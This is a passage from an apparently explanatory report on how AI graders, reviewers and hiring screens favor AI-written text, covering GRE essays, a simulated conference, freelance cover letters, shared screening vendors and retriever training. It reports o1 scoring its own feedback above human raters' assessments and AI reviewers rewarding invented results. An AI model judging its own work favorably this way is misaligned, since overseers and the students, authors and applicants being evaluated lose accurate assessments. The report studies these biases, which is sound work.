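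Bevilacqua and colleagues suggest that BERT and RoBERTa favored GPT text partly because all these models learned from similar sources, such as Wikipedia and large collections of web pages. The gap was smaller for GPT-4's essays than for GPT-3.5's. Another possibility is that BERT and RoBERTa were better judges, since they predicted the marks of human essays more accurately than the other programs.

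In *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) had ten models write 200 essays each for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. Professional GRE raters, who did not know that any of the essays were by AI, scored them from 0 to 6. So did e-rater, a program the GRE uses alongside its human raters.

| Writer | Human raters | e-rater | Difference |
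|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | +0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | +0.79 |
| Llama 1 13B | 1.82 | 4.04 | +2.22 |

E-rater gave full marks to 31.5% of GPT-4o's essays, while human raters gave full marks to 6.5%. The study did not report both e-rater and human scores for student essays, but earlier work had found that the two agreed well on such essays. If they also agreed well on this study's student essays, most of the difference is extra credit that e-rater gives to AI text.

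This program measures things like grammatical errors, word length and the number of sections in the argument, and doesn't use a language model. Zhong and colleagues explain that these features are useful for grading human essays, where good grammar tends to go with good thinking, but AI essays can have almost perfect grammar and shallow content. A grader that relies on such features can therefore overrate AI essays even if it doesn't find them familiar or recognize their author.

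People can reward the same signs if the rubric gives points for them. In Park and Han (2026), *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, three students of Korean language and literature scored six school pupils' essays and 24 essays by four language models. The AI essays averaged 71.8 out of 100 and the pupils' 53.4. Spelling and a suitably formal tone accounted for 8.2 points of the 18.4-point gap, and all three readers gave every AI essay full marks for spelling. The pupils did better on original content and natural phrasing, but the readers agreed poorly on both.

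This study is weak evidence about essays in general. It used only two pupils' essays at each of three school levels, and the readers were not fully blind, because they had helped design the rubric after learning who wrote an earlier set of essays. The rubric also gave half its points to expression, compared with 10 out of 45 in the national framework it drew on. But the study shows that a model grader could reproduce human scores exactly and still rank AI essays far above pupils' essays. In that case, a school would need to change what earns points, because a more accurate grader would give the same result.

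The AI essays' lead shrank from about 25 points at elementary level to 9 at high school. A comparison with schoolchildren's essays is therefore weak evidence about university students, whose writing is closer in quality to a model's, or better.

### Feedback on students' answers

The feedback experiment in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) has all four scores and used a prompted language model as its judge. Students in an introductory programming course had explained in plain English what short pieces of code did. OpenAI's o1 wrote feedback on each of 90 answers. Nine teaching assistants wrote feedback on 30 answers each, so every answer got feedback from three of them.

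Three of the researchers scored all 360 comments without knowing who or what had written them. They gave 0 to 2 points for each of five criteria: acknowledging what was right, identifying a mistake, suggesting how to improve, not giving away the answer, and speaking naturally to the student. Then o1 scored the comments with the same rubric.

The researchers gave o1's feedback an average score of 8.5 out of 10 and the teaching assistants' feedback an average of 7.9. Only two of the nine teaching assistants did better than o1. But o1 gave its own feedback higher scores than the researchers did, and gave the teaching assistants' feedback lower scores. General leniency or strictness can't explain both differences, since either one would have moved the two sets of scores in the same direction.

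Chen and colleagues call this self-preference, but o1 was the only AI writer and the only AI judge, so it could also be a preference for AI text in general. Part of the result also has a simpler explanation. The prompt for writing feedback told o1 to avoid giving away the answer, among other things. If o1 misjudged how much a hint revealed when writing it, it would probably misjudge it again when scoring it, and o1 did overrate its own comments on this criterion.

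Comment length does not seem to explain this. The best teaching assistant averaged 65 words per comment, close to o1's 61, while another averaged 22. The researchers scored the two assistants 9.6 and 7.0, but o1 rated them about equally.

The data date from late 2024 and cover one course and one model. Still, if a university choosing between AI feedback and teaching assistants has a model compare the two, the model may exaggerate a modest advantage or find one where there is none.

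### A simulated conference

Peer review has no answer key and often no detailed rubric, so style may influence the result more. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference in which language models wrote some of the papers and reviewed all of them.

The study used 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR, ten on each of ten topics. Given only a paper's keywords, an AI system searched the literature, came up with an idea, planned experiments and wrote its own paper in ICLR's format. To save time and money, the system reported predicted results instead of running the experiments.

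Another AI system then reviewed all 200 papers. Three simulated reviewers each gave a score from 1 to 10, read a simulated reply from the paper's author and scored the paper again. A simulated area chair, who oversees the reviewers, gave a seventh score. The system accepted a paper if the average of the seven was at least 6. In one example, a human-written paper on the fairness of language models got 6, 4 and 5, then 6, 5 and 5 after the reply, and 5 from the chair. Its average was 5.14, so the system rejected it.

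Before the simulation, Li and colleagues tested the reviewing system on 100 real submissions, half accepted and half rejected. It predicted the right decision 73.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test was easier than real reviewing because it left out many of the close cases. The accepted papers all had human scores of at least 6, and the rejected ones all had scores of at most 4.

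| | Human papers | AI papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Accepted | 49% | 78% |
| Scored higher than the other paper with the same keywords | 26% | 66% |

The average scores differed by less than 0.3 points, but the acceptance rates differed by 29 percentage points. The scores were bunched around the cutoff, so a small bonus changed many decisions.

The main experiment used DeepSeek models both to write and to review the papers, which could have produced self-preference. But on three topics where the researchers also tried other reviewers, GPT-4o scored the AI papers 0.18 points higher than the human ones, DeepSeek-R1 0.26 higher and a small Gemini model 0.35 higher. Since Gemini favored the DeepSeek papers more than DeepSeek did, most of the effect seems to come from a general preference for AI text or a real difference between the papers.

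The invented results complicate this. A system that predicts its results can report large, clean improvements, while real experiments often give messier ones. The reviewers had no way to tell which results were real, so the AI papers may have scored well for apparent substance as well as style. That would be a serious weakness in AI reviewing, but a different one from pro-AI bias, and human reviewers usually can't check whether an author ran the experiments either.

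To see whether people shared the preference, Li and colleagues took the 15 pairs in which the AI paper's lead was largest. They removed the figures and appendices from the human papers so that these would not reveal who wrote each paper. Thirteen people with graduate-level training in computer science, including three of the study's authors, served as judges, with two judging each pair. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of the 30 judgments and the AI paper in 33.3%, and the rest were ties.

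That is 17 judgments to 10, a split that chance could easily produce. It is fair evidence that people did not share the reviewing model's strong preference for the AI papers, but it doesn't show that they preferred the human ones. The researchers also chose the pairs because the model's scores were so far apart, and some of that distance was probably random error. People would probably see a smaller difference even if the model had no bias, so the 15 pairs can't show how much of the overall gap is bias.

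Some of the "human" papers may have been written with AI help. Many were about recent topics such as hallucination in language models, so their authors probably had access to AI writing tools. If some used them, the experiment would understate the difference between AI papers and unaided ones.

### Revising the rejected papers

In later rounds, a DeepSeek model revised the rejected papers in response to the reviews and resubmitted them. The AI papers' average score rose from 5.79 to 6.09, and the human papers' from 5.66 to 6.02. The system had accepted every AI paper after two rounds of revision but still rejected 5% of the human papers after five.

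Some of the improvement was real. Two of the researchers compared the old and new versions of the AI papers and judged that 81 of the 174 problems that rewriting could fix had improved. But these papers were in the second round because their first scores were low. Some of those scores were probably low by chance and would have risen a little on a second review without any changes. For human papers, revision also replaced some of the author's prose with a model's, so their gain may partly reflect a preference for AI text. Resubmitting a few unchanged papers would have shown how much of the rise was due to chance.

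Li and colleagues describe the papers that the simulation never accepted as work that experts valued but the model underrated. ICLR did accept one of them in 2024. But as a group they had received about 5 out of 10 from ICLR's human reviewers, below the simulation's cutoff of 6. The model's rejections don't seem clearly wrong on that evidence.

### Which features the reviewing model rewarded

The AI papers were shorter than the human ones, averaging 4,615 words compared with 5,548, and had shorter sentences and paragraphs. They also used more varied and difficult vocabulary and fewer subordinate clauses. Across all 200 papers, each of these features was correlated with higher review scores. The correlation with score was 0.28 for the share of distinct words and −0.19 for paper length.

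These correlations don't show that the features caused the higher scores. Half of the 200 papers were by AI, and those scored higher, so any feature more common in AI papers would correlate with the score, even if a reviewer ignored it. Separate correlations for human and AI papers would be more informative. The vocabulary measure also depends on length, because a longer text repeats more of its words.

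The effect of length is the opposite of what Corsi and colleagues found in student essays, where models gave longer work higher marks. Models may therefore have no general preference for long or short text. They may treat length as a sign of effort in a student essay but of wordiness in a conference paper.

The polishing experiment is better evidence because it changed the writing but not the research. A model rewrote human papers paragraph by paragraph, with instructions to keep the content. Scores rose as it rewrote more of each paper. With 40% of the text polished, the average rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This increase is nearly as large as the gap between human and AI papers in the main experiment, and it would take a paper that scored 5.8 past the cutoff.

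Polishing made the papers more like AI papers on most of the style measures, which fits the idea that the reviewing model rewards AI style. But the researchers didn't have people score the polished papers, and a human reviewer might have raised the scores too if the original English was awkward. The same doubt applies to the polished résumés.

Li and colleagues also found that human papers scored lower when their abstracts contained more words such as "bias", "risk", "attack" and "limitation", while AI papers with more of these words scored higher. The AI abstracts stayed positive in tone whatever their subject, so the researchers suspect that the reviewing model marks down negative framing. If so, a study reporting that a method fails would be at a disadvantage against one presenting a fix for the same failure. But the word list also includes "gap", "drop" and "challenging", which appear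 in papers of every kind. A direct test would give the model two versions of one abstract, one framed as a warning and the other as an opportunity.

### How to read data from real conferences

Li and colleagues note that real reviewers sometimes hand their work to a language model even where the conference forbids it. Researchers can easily be misled if they look for bias in real reviewing by checking whether AI-written reviews give higher scores to AI-assisted papers. The invented averages below show why.

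| | Unaided papers | AI-assisted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviews | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| AI reviews | 5.9 | 5.7 |

The AI reviews score the assisted papers lower than the unaided ones, but they may still favor them, since the human reviews suggest that the assisted papers are weaker. Perhaps authors in a hurry rely more on AI. The AI reviews score assisted papers 0.5 points higher than the human reviews do, but this gap alone would overstate the bias because they also score unaided papers 0.3 points higher. The calculation used for essays gives an excess of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 points.

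Researchers usually have to use a detector to guess which papers and reviews involved AI, and detectors make mistakes. If 10% of the papers in each column and 10% of the reviews in each row are misclassified at random, the excess is multiplied by 0.8 twice, falling from 0.2 to about 0.13. But the errors may not be random. A detector that mistakes polished human prose for AI text would put those papers in the assisted column. If AI reviewers like polished prose, they would then appear to favor AI-assisted papers even if authorship made no difference.

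Reviewers who use AI may also be busier than those who don't, or know less about the subject, and either could affect their scores. A conference could avoid this problem by giving every paper both a human review and an AI review, as AAAI-26 did for papers in full review, provided that the AI also gave a score.

Papers produced without AI are also becoming hard to find, since every ICLR paper that Leysen and colleagues sampled reported some use of it. Researchers studying such a conference would have to compare light use with heavy use, but some authors describe their use too vaguely for that. Researchers could avoid relying on detectors or authors' statements by using AI to polish a random selection of papers, with the authors' permission, before an experimental review.

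### Grant proposals

None of these experiments used grant proposals, so applying their results to funding is guesswork. The effect may be larger for proposals because they describe work that no one has done yet, so a reviewer has fewer results to judge and may give more weight to how convincing the plan sounds. But funders also consider the applicant's record and budget, which a chatbot can't improve much.

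The labeling test on research proposals described earlier does not settle this, because it did not compare AI prose with human prose. A funder could make that comparison using proposals written before AI writing tools were common. It could have a model polish half of them without changing the research plan, then have both a model and a blind panel of experts score them all. The panel's scores would show how much of any gain in the model's scores came from clearer writing.

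### A grade and a place

A preference for AI text affects grading and reviewing differently because a university can give any number of students a top grade, while a conference or funder has a limited number of places. Suppose there are 1,000 pieces of work whose scores follow a normal curve, and AI polishing raises a score by a fifth of a standard deviation. The university gives a top grade to every essay above a fixed mark, which a quarter of unpolished essays reach. The conference accepts the best 250 papers.

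| Who uses AI polishing | Top grades | Conference places |
|---|---|---|
| No one | 250 | 250 |
| Half of the authors | 159 polished, 125 unaided | 141 polished, 109 unaided |
| Everyone | 318 | 250 |

When half of the students use AI, 34 more of those who use it get a top grade, and no unaided student loses one. Unaided students are still harmed indirectly, because employers can learn less from a top grade when more students have one, and a scholarship committee that ranks students by their marks will put some unaided students lower. At the conference, polished papers gain 16 places, all taken from unaided authors. If everyone uses AI, the university gives 68 more top grades, while the conference accepts the same number of papers as before and no group has an advantage.

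Some universities limit the share of top grades, so students compete for them as papers compete for places at the conference. In those courses, the models' tendency to bunch marks toward the middle would make the bias more harmful. If a model grader halved the spread of marks but still gave polished essays the same number of extra points, the bonus would equal two-fifths of a standard deviation. Of 250 top grades, polished essays would then receive 156 and unaided essays 94.

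## Pressure to have AI rewrite human work

If a screening model favors AI text, each applicant does better by using AI, whatever the other applicants do. An applicant who uses it stands out when few others do, and one who writes unaided falls behind when nearly everyone else uses it.

### A shortlist with a fixed number of places

Suppose an employer shortlists one applicant in ten, and AI users get through at 1.4 times the rate of equally good applicants who write unaided. The 1.4 is an illustration. It is near the middle of the 1.23 to 1.6 that Xu and colleagues' wording implies for their simulated résumé shortlist, and below the 1.6 to 4 that their chart suggests. Let s be the share of applicants who use AI and u an unaided applicant's chance, so that an AI user's chance is 1.4u. The average chance has to stay at 0.1, because the number of places does not change:

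(1 − s) × u + s × 1.4u = 0.1

u = 0.1 / (1 − s + 1.4s)

| Share who use AI | Unaided applicant's chance | AI user's chance | Gain from switching to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no one | 10.0% | 14.0% | 4.0 points |
| Half | 8.3% | 11.7% | 3.3 points |
| Nine in ten | 7.4% | 10.3% | 2.9 points |
| Almost everyone | 7.1% | 10.0% | 2.9 points |

The first people to use AI gain 4 points over the 10% that everyone had before. That gain disappears as use spreads, and the last to switch only get back to 10%. Someone who keeps writing unaided loses nothing at first but ends up losing 2.9 points. Switching helps at every stage, although a little less once most people have switched.

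Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma if using AI has a downside for applicants, such as a subscription fee or the discomfort of sending a letter that doesn't sound like them. Everyone accepts the downside, no one ends up with a better chance than before, and no one can gain by stopping alone. But AI also saves time, so applicants who hate writing cover letters may still prefer this outcome.

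The model assumes that AI users and unaided applicants are equally good, that the size of the pool stays the same, and that there is a fixed number of places rather than a fixed passing score. If AI makes applying so easy that applications double, everyone's chance of getting a place halves.

The last assumption is that the ratio stays at 1.4 as AI use spreads. It roughly does if using AI adds a fifth of a standard deviation to a normally distributed score, as in the earlier conference example. With one place for every ten applicants, the ratio is then 1.40 when almost no one uses AI and 1.44 when almost everyone does. If human readers mark down suspected AI use, the ratio could fall below 1, and applicants would have an incentive to avoid AI.

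### How applicants respond

Kulveit (2025), a co-author of the experiments on products, abstracts and films, announced them on social media and warned that readers might be affected. He has publicly advised people to run their work past a model first. Vigneswaran (2026) gives academics similar advice in *How to make your academic work visible to AI*, telling them to make their publications legible to language models.

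Survey estimates of how many applicants use AI vary, partly because the surveys cover different groups and use different questions. Kogod School of Business' *Student Concerns About AI Tempering Their Use of It in Job Search* (2026) reports that 33% of American students graduating in 2025 used AI in their job search. About 62% of those students, or a fifth of all respondents, used it to create a résumé. Kurtuy's *The Resume Report 2026* (2026), based on a résumé company's poll of 2,000 American adults, reports that 42.6% had used AI the last time they updated a résumé. Fortune (2025) reports that three in four American job seekers polish their applications with AI.

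The clearest sign that AI use is growing comes from two user surveys by the Austrian job site karriere.at. According to APA-OTS's *Bewerbungsunterlagen* (2026), the share of users who had ever used AI for application documents rose from 27% in 2024 to 50% in 2026. In the shortlist model, an unaided applicant's chance would be 8.8% if a third of applicants used AI and 7.7% if three quarters did.

These surveys don't show that people use AI because they expect an AI judge, since AI saves time whoever reads the result. Some applicants do seem to have an AI judge in mind. *Job applicants know AI is reading their CV* (Cawley, 2026) describes people who rewrite their files to get past the first stage. But there is also pressure to avoid sounding like AI, and *Neither side thinks hiring is working* (Cawley, 2026) is about young job seekers who rewrite their CVs for that reason.

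Experiments can separate the effect of having an AI judge from the convenience of using AI. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, 208 people wrote captions for 20 photographs and earned a dollar for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that ChatGPT would decide the bonuses, and told the others that a person would. Those who were told ChatGPT would decide pasted in text about twice as often as the others and wrote longer captions in less time.

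If this was a strategy, it failed, because when ChatGPT later graded all the captions, it gave those written for ChatGPT an average of 6.05 out of 9 and those written for a person 6.32. Human graders slightly preferred the ChatGPT group's captions, mainly because that group pasted more and the graders liked the pasted captions. But when the researchers adjusted for length, both ChatGPT and the human graders rated the ChatGPT group's work lower. People may take less care when they don't expect a person to read what they write.

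Applicants also change how they describe themselves. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In one, people rated on a 7-point scale how analytically they approach tasks. Their ratings averaged 5.42 when no one was assessing them, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected an AI. In another study, telling people that a human would make the final decision after an AI screen weakened the effect but did not remove it.

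The cause seems to be a belief that AI values analysis over intuition. The effect disappeared when researchers had participants write down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong. None of these studies tested whether models actually favor analytical people, so an untested belief about what AI judges favor may be enough to change how applicants present themselves.

Goergen and colleagues estimate that if an employer required a score of at least 6, 27% of participants would qualify only with an AI assessor. This figure probably overstates the effect, because participants gave the two sets of answers days apart, and some people would cross the cutoff by chance even with the same assessor both times. The share who qualified only with a human assessor would help show how much of the 27% is random variation.

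### One text for most judges

Applicants usually don't know which model an employer uses, but they may still be able to tailor their writing to it, because evidence from AI search engines suggests that different models' preferences overlap a great deal.

Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, built search engines on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. For each question, the engine wrote an answer from five web pages. The researchers took the two pages whose prominence in the answer differed most and had a model explain the difference. They then merged the explanations into a short list of rules, such as covering the topic comprehensively.

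To compare two engines, they labeled the rules with keywords and calculated

overlap = keywords common to both engines / all keywords used for either engine.

For research questions, the overlap was 79% between Gemini and GPT and 84% between Claude and each of the others. These percentages would match 15 and 16 shared keywords out of 19. If the lists were that short, one keyword would change the overlap by about five points.

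Each question has five pages, so a page starts with about 20% of the answer. Rewriting one page to follow the rules raised its share to 44% on Gemini, 35% on GPT and 31% on Claude. Gemini's rules also helped on the other two engines, though each engine's own rules worked better. The subject mattered more than the company. On Gemini, the rules for shopping questions overlapped by only 35% and 40% with those for the two more general sets of questions. It may therefore be more important for a writer to know what kind of text the judge favors than which model it is.

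Choosing sources for an answer differs from choosing a candidate, and many of the rules concern content as well as style. The engines also used small models that are now old. Still, the result fits the résumé experiment, in which using a chatbot mattered far more than which one it was. It also has the same limit as the shortlist, because the shares of the five pages add up to about 100%. If all five owners rewrote their pages, the average share would return to about 20%.

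### What a tailored letter tells an employer

Before AI writing tools, a letter written for a specific job was evidence that the worker suited it, because writing the letter took effort and a well-suited worker had more reason to make that effort. Economists call this a costly signal. Two studies of Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short projects, examine what happened when the effort was no longer necessary.

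Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used a language model to score how well proposals for coding jobs responded to the job post. Before ChatGPT, scoring one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering their bid by about $26, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. After March 2024, the same increase in score was worth only about $15.

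Employers had good reason to care less about a proposal's score. In the earlier period, workers had spent more time on higher-scoring proposals, and hired workers whose proposals scored higher were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Later, the score no longer predicted the rating. Among proposals from the website's own AI tool, the higher-scoring ones had taken workers less time.

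In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the April 2023 launch of that tool, which wrote a cover letter with one click. Employers could not see who had used it. The researchers measured tailoring by the keywords a letter shared with the job post. After the launch, the link between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer weakened by 52%.

The link weakened by 70% for letters from the tool, but also by 36% for other letters. Some of those may have come from ChatGPT, which the researchers could not observe. Even so, the result suggests that people who still wrote their own letters lost some of the benefit of doing so. This disadvantage is in addition to the lower chance that unaided writers had in the shortlist model.

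It is less clear whether employers ended up hiring worse workers. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information. The simulated employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, because real employers still gave tailored proposals some weight.

Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages in the first five months, but stable hiring totals don't show who got the jobs. Employers relied more on reputation scores, which summarize a worker's past jobs on the website, and the link between reputation and getting a reply grew by 22%. Galdin and Silbert's estimates suggest that reputation is a poor substitute for the letter, since reputation and the other visible facts about a worker explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Even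 if it were a good substitute, newcomers would lose out because they have no record yet.

Both studies examined how human employers chose workers, not how models did. Employers with previous hiring experience on the website discounted tailored letters the most, perhaps because they noticed that the letters had changed. A screening model doesn't adjust this way unless someone retrains it or changes its instructions. AI-written text could therefore keep its advantage longer with a model judge than with a person, although I know of no direct test.

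### Loss of variety

People often complain that AI makes all applications sound alike. A hiring-industry source told Fortune that employers can no longer tell applicants apart, and University at Buffalo's *AI in the application* (2026) warns students that generic AI letters can make them go unnoticed.

The Freelancer.com data do not entirely support this. Proposal scores became more spread out after ChatGPT's release, with the standard deviation rising from 2.96 to 4.63, perhaps because only some workers used AI. But the scores mainly measure how well a proposal fits the job, so two proposals with very different scores could still share the same phrases and structure.

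Inoshita and colleagues examined structure more directly. They had a model rewrite each of 1,375 student essays on two topics with three prompts, ranging from a simple request for improvement to detailed instructions about the argument. Another model then measured features of all the essays. Rewriting reduced the variance in how the essays connected their ideas by 70% to 78%. Some of this reduction may come from the scale, because essays that all score near the top have little room to differ.

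Rewriting made the range of perspectives more varied, however, and the detailed instructions also made the depth of argument more varied. How much variety remains therefore depends partly on what people ask the model to do. An applicant who asks the model to improve a draft is probably more likely to get a standard letter than one who asks for help with a particular weakness.

Earlier studies reviewed by Inoshita and colleagues suggest that AI can help individual writers while making a group's ideas less varied. In an experiment by Anderson and colleagues (2024), people who used ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but their ideas were more like one another's. Moon and colleagues (2025) found that each additional college admissions essay written by a human contributed more new ideas than each additional one by GPT-4, so an admissions office would learn less from reading more AI-written essays.

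Applicants could also appear more alike without using AI to write. In *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (2026), Goergen and colleagues warn that applicants look more uniform to employers when they emphasize analytical strengths and play down empathy and creativity for an AI assessor.

### When help with writing reveals ability

Writing help can also make an applicant's ability easier to see. A good programmer may be turned down for a job because of awkward English. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, a tool that corrected errors helped people get hired without making employers less satisfied. Cui and colleagues found that the letter-writing tool improved tailoring most for workers who had previously written generic letters.

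The effect probably depends on what the employer was learning from the text. If grammar doesn't matter for the job, having AI correct it removes a distraction. Having AI write the whole letter also removes evidence that the applicant read the job post and thought about it. Galdin and Silbert's data from before ChatGPT fit this distinction, because employers valued signs of tailoring but showed no clear preference for general qualities such as correct English and a professional tone. The lack of a clear preference for correct English is hard to reconcile with the benefit of error correction in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, which randomly assigned the tool on a different marketplace.

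Applicants who use AI can also put in their own effort. Most workers who used the Freelancer.com tool submitted its letters with little or no editing. When the same worker spent one standard deviation longer on editing, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, an increase equal to about two thirds of the average chance for letters from the tool. The extra time may not have caused the whole difference, since people probably edit more carefully when a job suits them.

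## How small advantages add up across stages and institutions

In the shortlist example, applicants who used AI made the shortlist at 1.4 times the rate of equally good applicants who wrote unaided. An advantage of that size could grow if models judge the same application several times, if many employers use similar models, or if the favored text helps train the models that judge later applications. The growth across stages is calculated rather than observed, and the case for growth over time is mostly theoretical. Researchers do have data on repeated rejection by a shared screening system, but that system doesn't read text.

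### Several rounds of judging

An applicant has to pass every stage to get the job, so the advantage ratios of the stages multiply. If the ratio r is the same at each of n stages,

overall ratio = rⁿ.

With r = 1.4, the overall ratio is 1.96 after two stages and 2.74 after three. Suppose each stage passes 10% of unaided applicants and 14% of AI users. If each group starts with 10,000 applicants, about 10 unaided applicants and 27 AI users would remain after three stages.

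The formula works only if r stays the same among people who passed the earlier stages, and often it doesn't. The table uses the earlier assumptions that AI adds a fifth of a standard deviation to a normally distributed score and that few applicants use it.

| Three stages | Overall ratio |
|---|---|
| Three unrelated AI scores, with one in ten passing each time | 2.7 |
| One AI score used three times, with a higher cutoff each time | 1.9 |
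| Three unrelated AI scores, with one in ten passing the first stage and half passing each later one | 1.9 |
| Two unrelated AI scores, then an interview that ignores the text | 2.0 |

If the same model gives the same text the same score, a second reading adds little. The ratio r also depends on how selective the stage is. When 50% of unaided applicants pass, the same bonus raises an AI user's chance only to 58%, a ratio of 1.16. When 80% of unaided applicants pass, r can't exceed 1.25, however biased the judge is.

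An interview stops the ratio from growing but doesn't undo the earlier advantage, because applicants the model rejected are never interviewed. Interviewers might mark down candidates who speak much less fluently than they seem to write, which would bring r below 1 at that stage.

The evidence on r comes from Xu and colleagues' simulation of a single shortlist, which did not follow applicants through later rounds. The figure of 2.7 therefore illustrates how the ratio could grow, and real hiring would probably produce less growth from the same starting ratio.

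### Many employers with one vendor

Applying to more employers normally protects applicants against one bad judge. Suppose an applicant who doesn't use AI has a 10% chance at each of ten employers, and one who does has a 14% chance.

| | Unaided applicant passes at least once | AI user passes at least once | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One employer | 10% | 14% | 1.4 |
| Ten employers that decide independently | 65% | 78% | 1.2 |
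| Ten employers that share one verdict | 10% | 14% | 1.4 |

Both applicants do much better when the ten employers decide independently than when they share a verdict, because under a shared verdict nine of the ten applications add nothing to an applicant's chances. Independent decisions also shrink the ratio between the two applicants' chances, even though all ten employers favor AI text.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) looked for repeated rejection in the records of pymetrics, a company whose software screened applicants for 156 employers. The data cover 3.4 million people and 4.2 million applications from 2018 to 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and planning ability. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model on the game results of at least 50 people already doing the job, then used it to recommend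 some applicants and not others. The researchers treated "not recommended" as a rejection, because the average position drew 2,404 applications and employers could not read them all.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. If the decisions had been independent and every position had rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, those figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The researchers' own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, was also well below the observed figures. The figure for ten positions is less certain because it is based on only 522 people, about 21 of whom were rejected everywhere, while the figure for four positions is based on 35,712 people.

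The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 past applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models, but applicants don't apply everywhere. When the researchers drew positions at random from those that similar applicants had tried, it took 25 applications to push the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

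This is partly because pymetrics kept an applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days. Someone who sends one résumé to several employers that use the same screening model is in a similar position.

Repeated rejection may be fair, because some people may be a poor fit for every job they try, and the study had no separate measure of ability. The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment in which 83,000 fictitious applications went to 108 large American companies, and rejections were no more concentrated than chance would predict. But the résumés in that experiment were designed to be about equally appealing, so there was little difference in quality for employers to agree on. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the repeated rejection came from employers using the same vendor.

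The study's other main finding is that about 26% of Black applicants' applications went to positions where the system recommended Black applicants at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most-recommended group. The researchers summarize both findings in Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*. Neither finding is evidence of a preference for AI text, since pymetrics scored games and no language model read anything. The study shows only that the same people can be rejected repeatedly when employers share a vendor. A preference for AI text could spread in the same way.

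### Different vendors with similar verdicts

Buying from different vendors does less to prevent a shared verdict than employers might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models from five companies rate how well 60 résumés fit 30 jobs. They then simulated employers who all had the same job description and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants.

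If all 20 employers use one model, 75% of applicants get no interview. If their rankings are unrelated, the figure is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Using a variety of models therefore greatly reduced the share of applicants without an interview, but left it far higher than unrelated rankings would have.

Some of those applicants probably deserved to be rejected, so agreement alone doesn't show a shared mistake. The researchers also compared the models' ratings with their own ratings, and the differences were strongly correlated across models. That correlation may overstate the shared error, because a mistake in the human rating would make every model seem wrong in the same direction. On multiple-choice questions with known answers, where this problem doesn't arise, two models that were both wrong gave the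 same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so better models may make employers' decisions more alike.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. A standard formula shows what this does to the value of a panel:

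equivalent number of independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5.

Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth fewer than five independent ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between language models and another kind of judging software, even in the vendors' more advanced versions.

These studies measured errors in general. The closest evidence on whether models share a preference for AI text comes from the product experiment, in which all five models favored GPT-4's descriptions. If every vendor's model favors AI text, using several vendors may change which applicants who write without AI pass screening but have little effect on how many do.

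There is also a case for employers sharing a model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that they still have jobs to fill. Once the top candidate takes one job, the next employer has to choose from the people who remain, so someone rejected by one employer may still be hired by another. A shared model may leave the same number of people without a job as separate models would, though probably different people.

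Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer hired one person. When all employers used the same model, applicants who got a job were more likely to get one they wanted, because the favored applicants had several offers to choose from. With a shared model, applying to 30 employers instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when employers' rankings were unrelated. The smaller advantage from sending many applications helps people who can't apply widely. But if the shared model favors AI text, the people left without a job will more often be those who wrote without AI.

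### Text that trains the next judge

Suppose a fifth of the texts submitted to a journal are machine-written, and the judge accepts them at 1.4 times the rate of human-written ones. If each new round of submissions has the same mix as the texts accepted in the previous round, the ratio of machine-written to human-written texts grows by a factor of 1.4 each round. After three rounds, the machine-written share has risen from 20% to 41%.

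The judge's preference stays the same in this example. It would grow only if new models trained on the published text and came to favor that kind of text more strongly.

In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) tested the second step in dense retrievers, programs that rank passages for a search engine by comparing their meaning with the question. The collection contained each human-written passage and a Llama 2 rewrite with the same meaning. The table shows how often one retriever, Contriever, put the correct passage first on a set of general questions.

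| Extra training | Human version first | Machine version first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| Human passages | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| Machine rewrites of those passages | 22.1% | 36.7% |
| MS MARCO, a general dataset from 2016 | 25.9% | 32.5% |

The researchers trained four retrievers on two sets of questions. In all eight cases, training on the rewrites rather than the originals shifted the rankings toward machine text. In seven, the retriever then ranked the machine version first more often than the human one.

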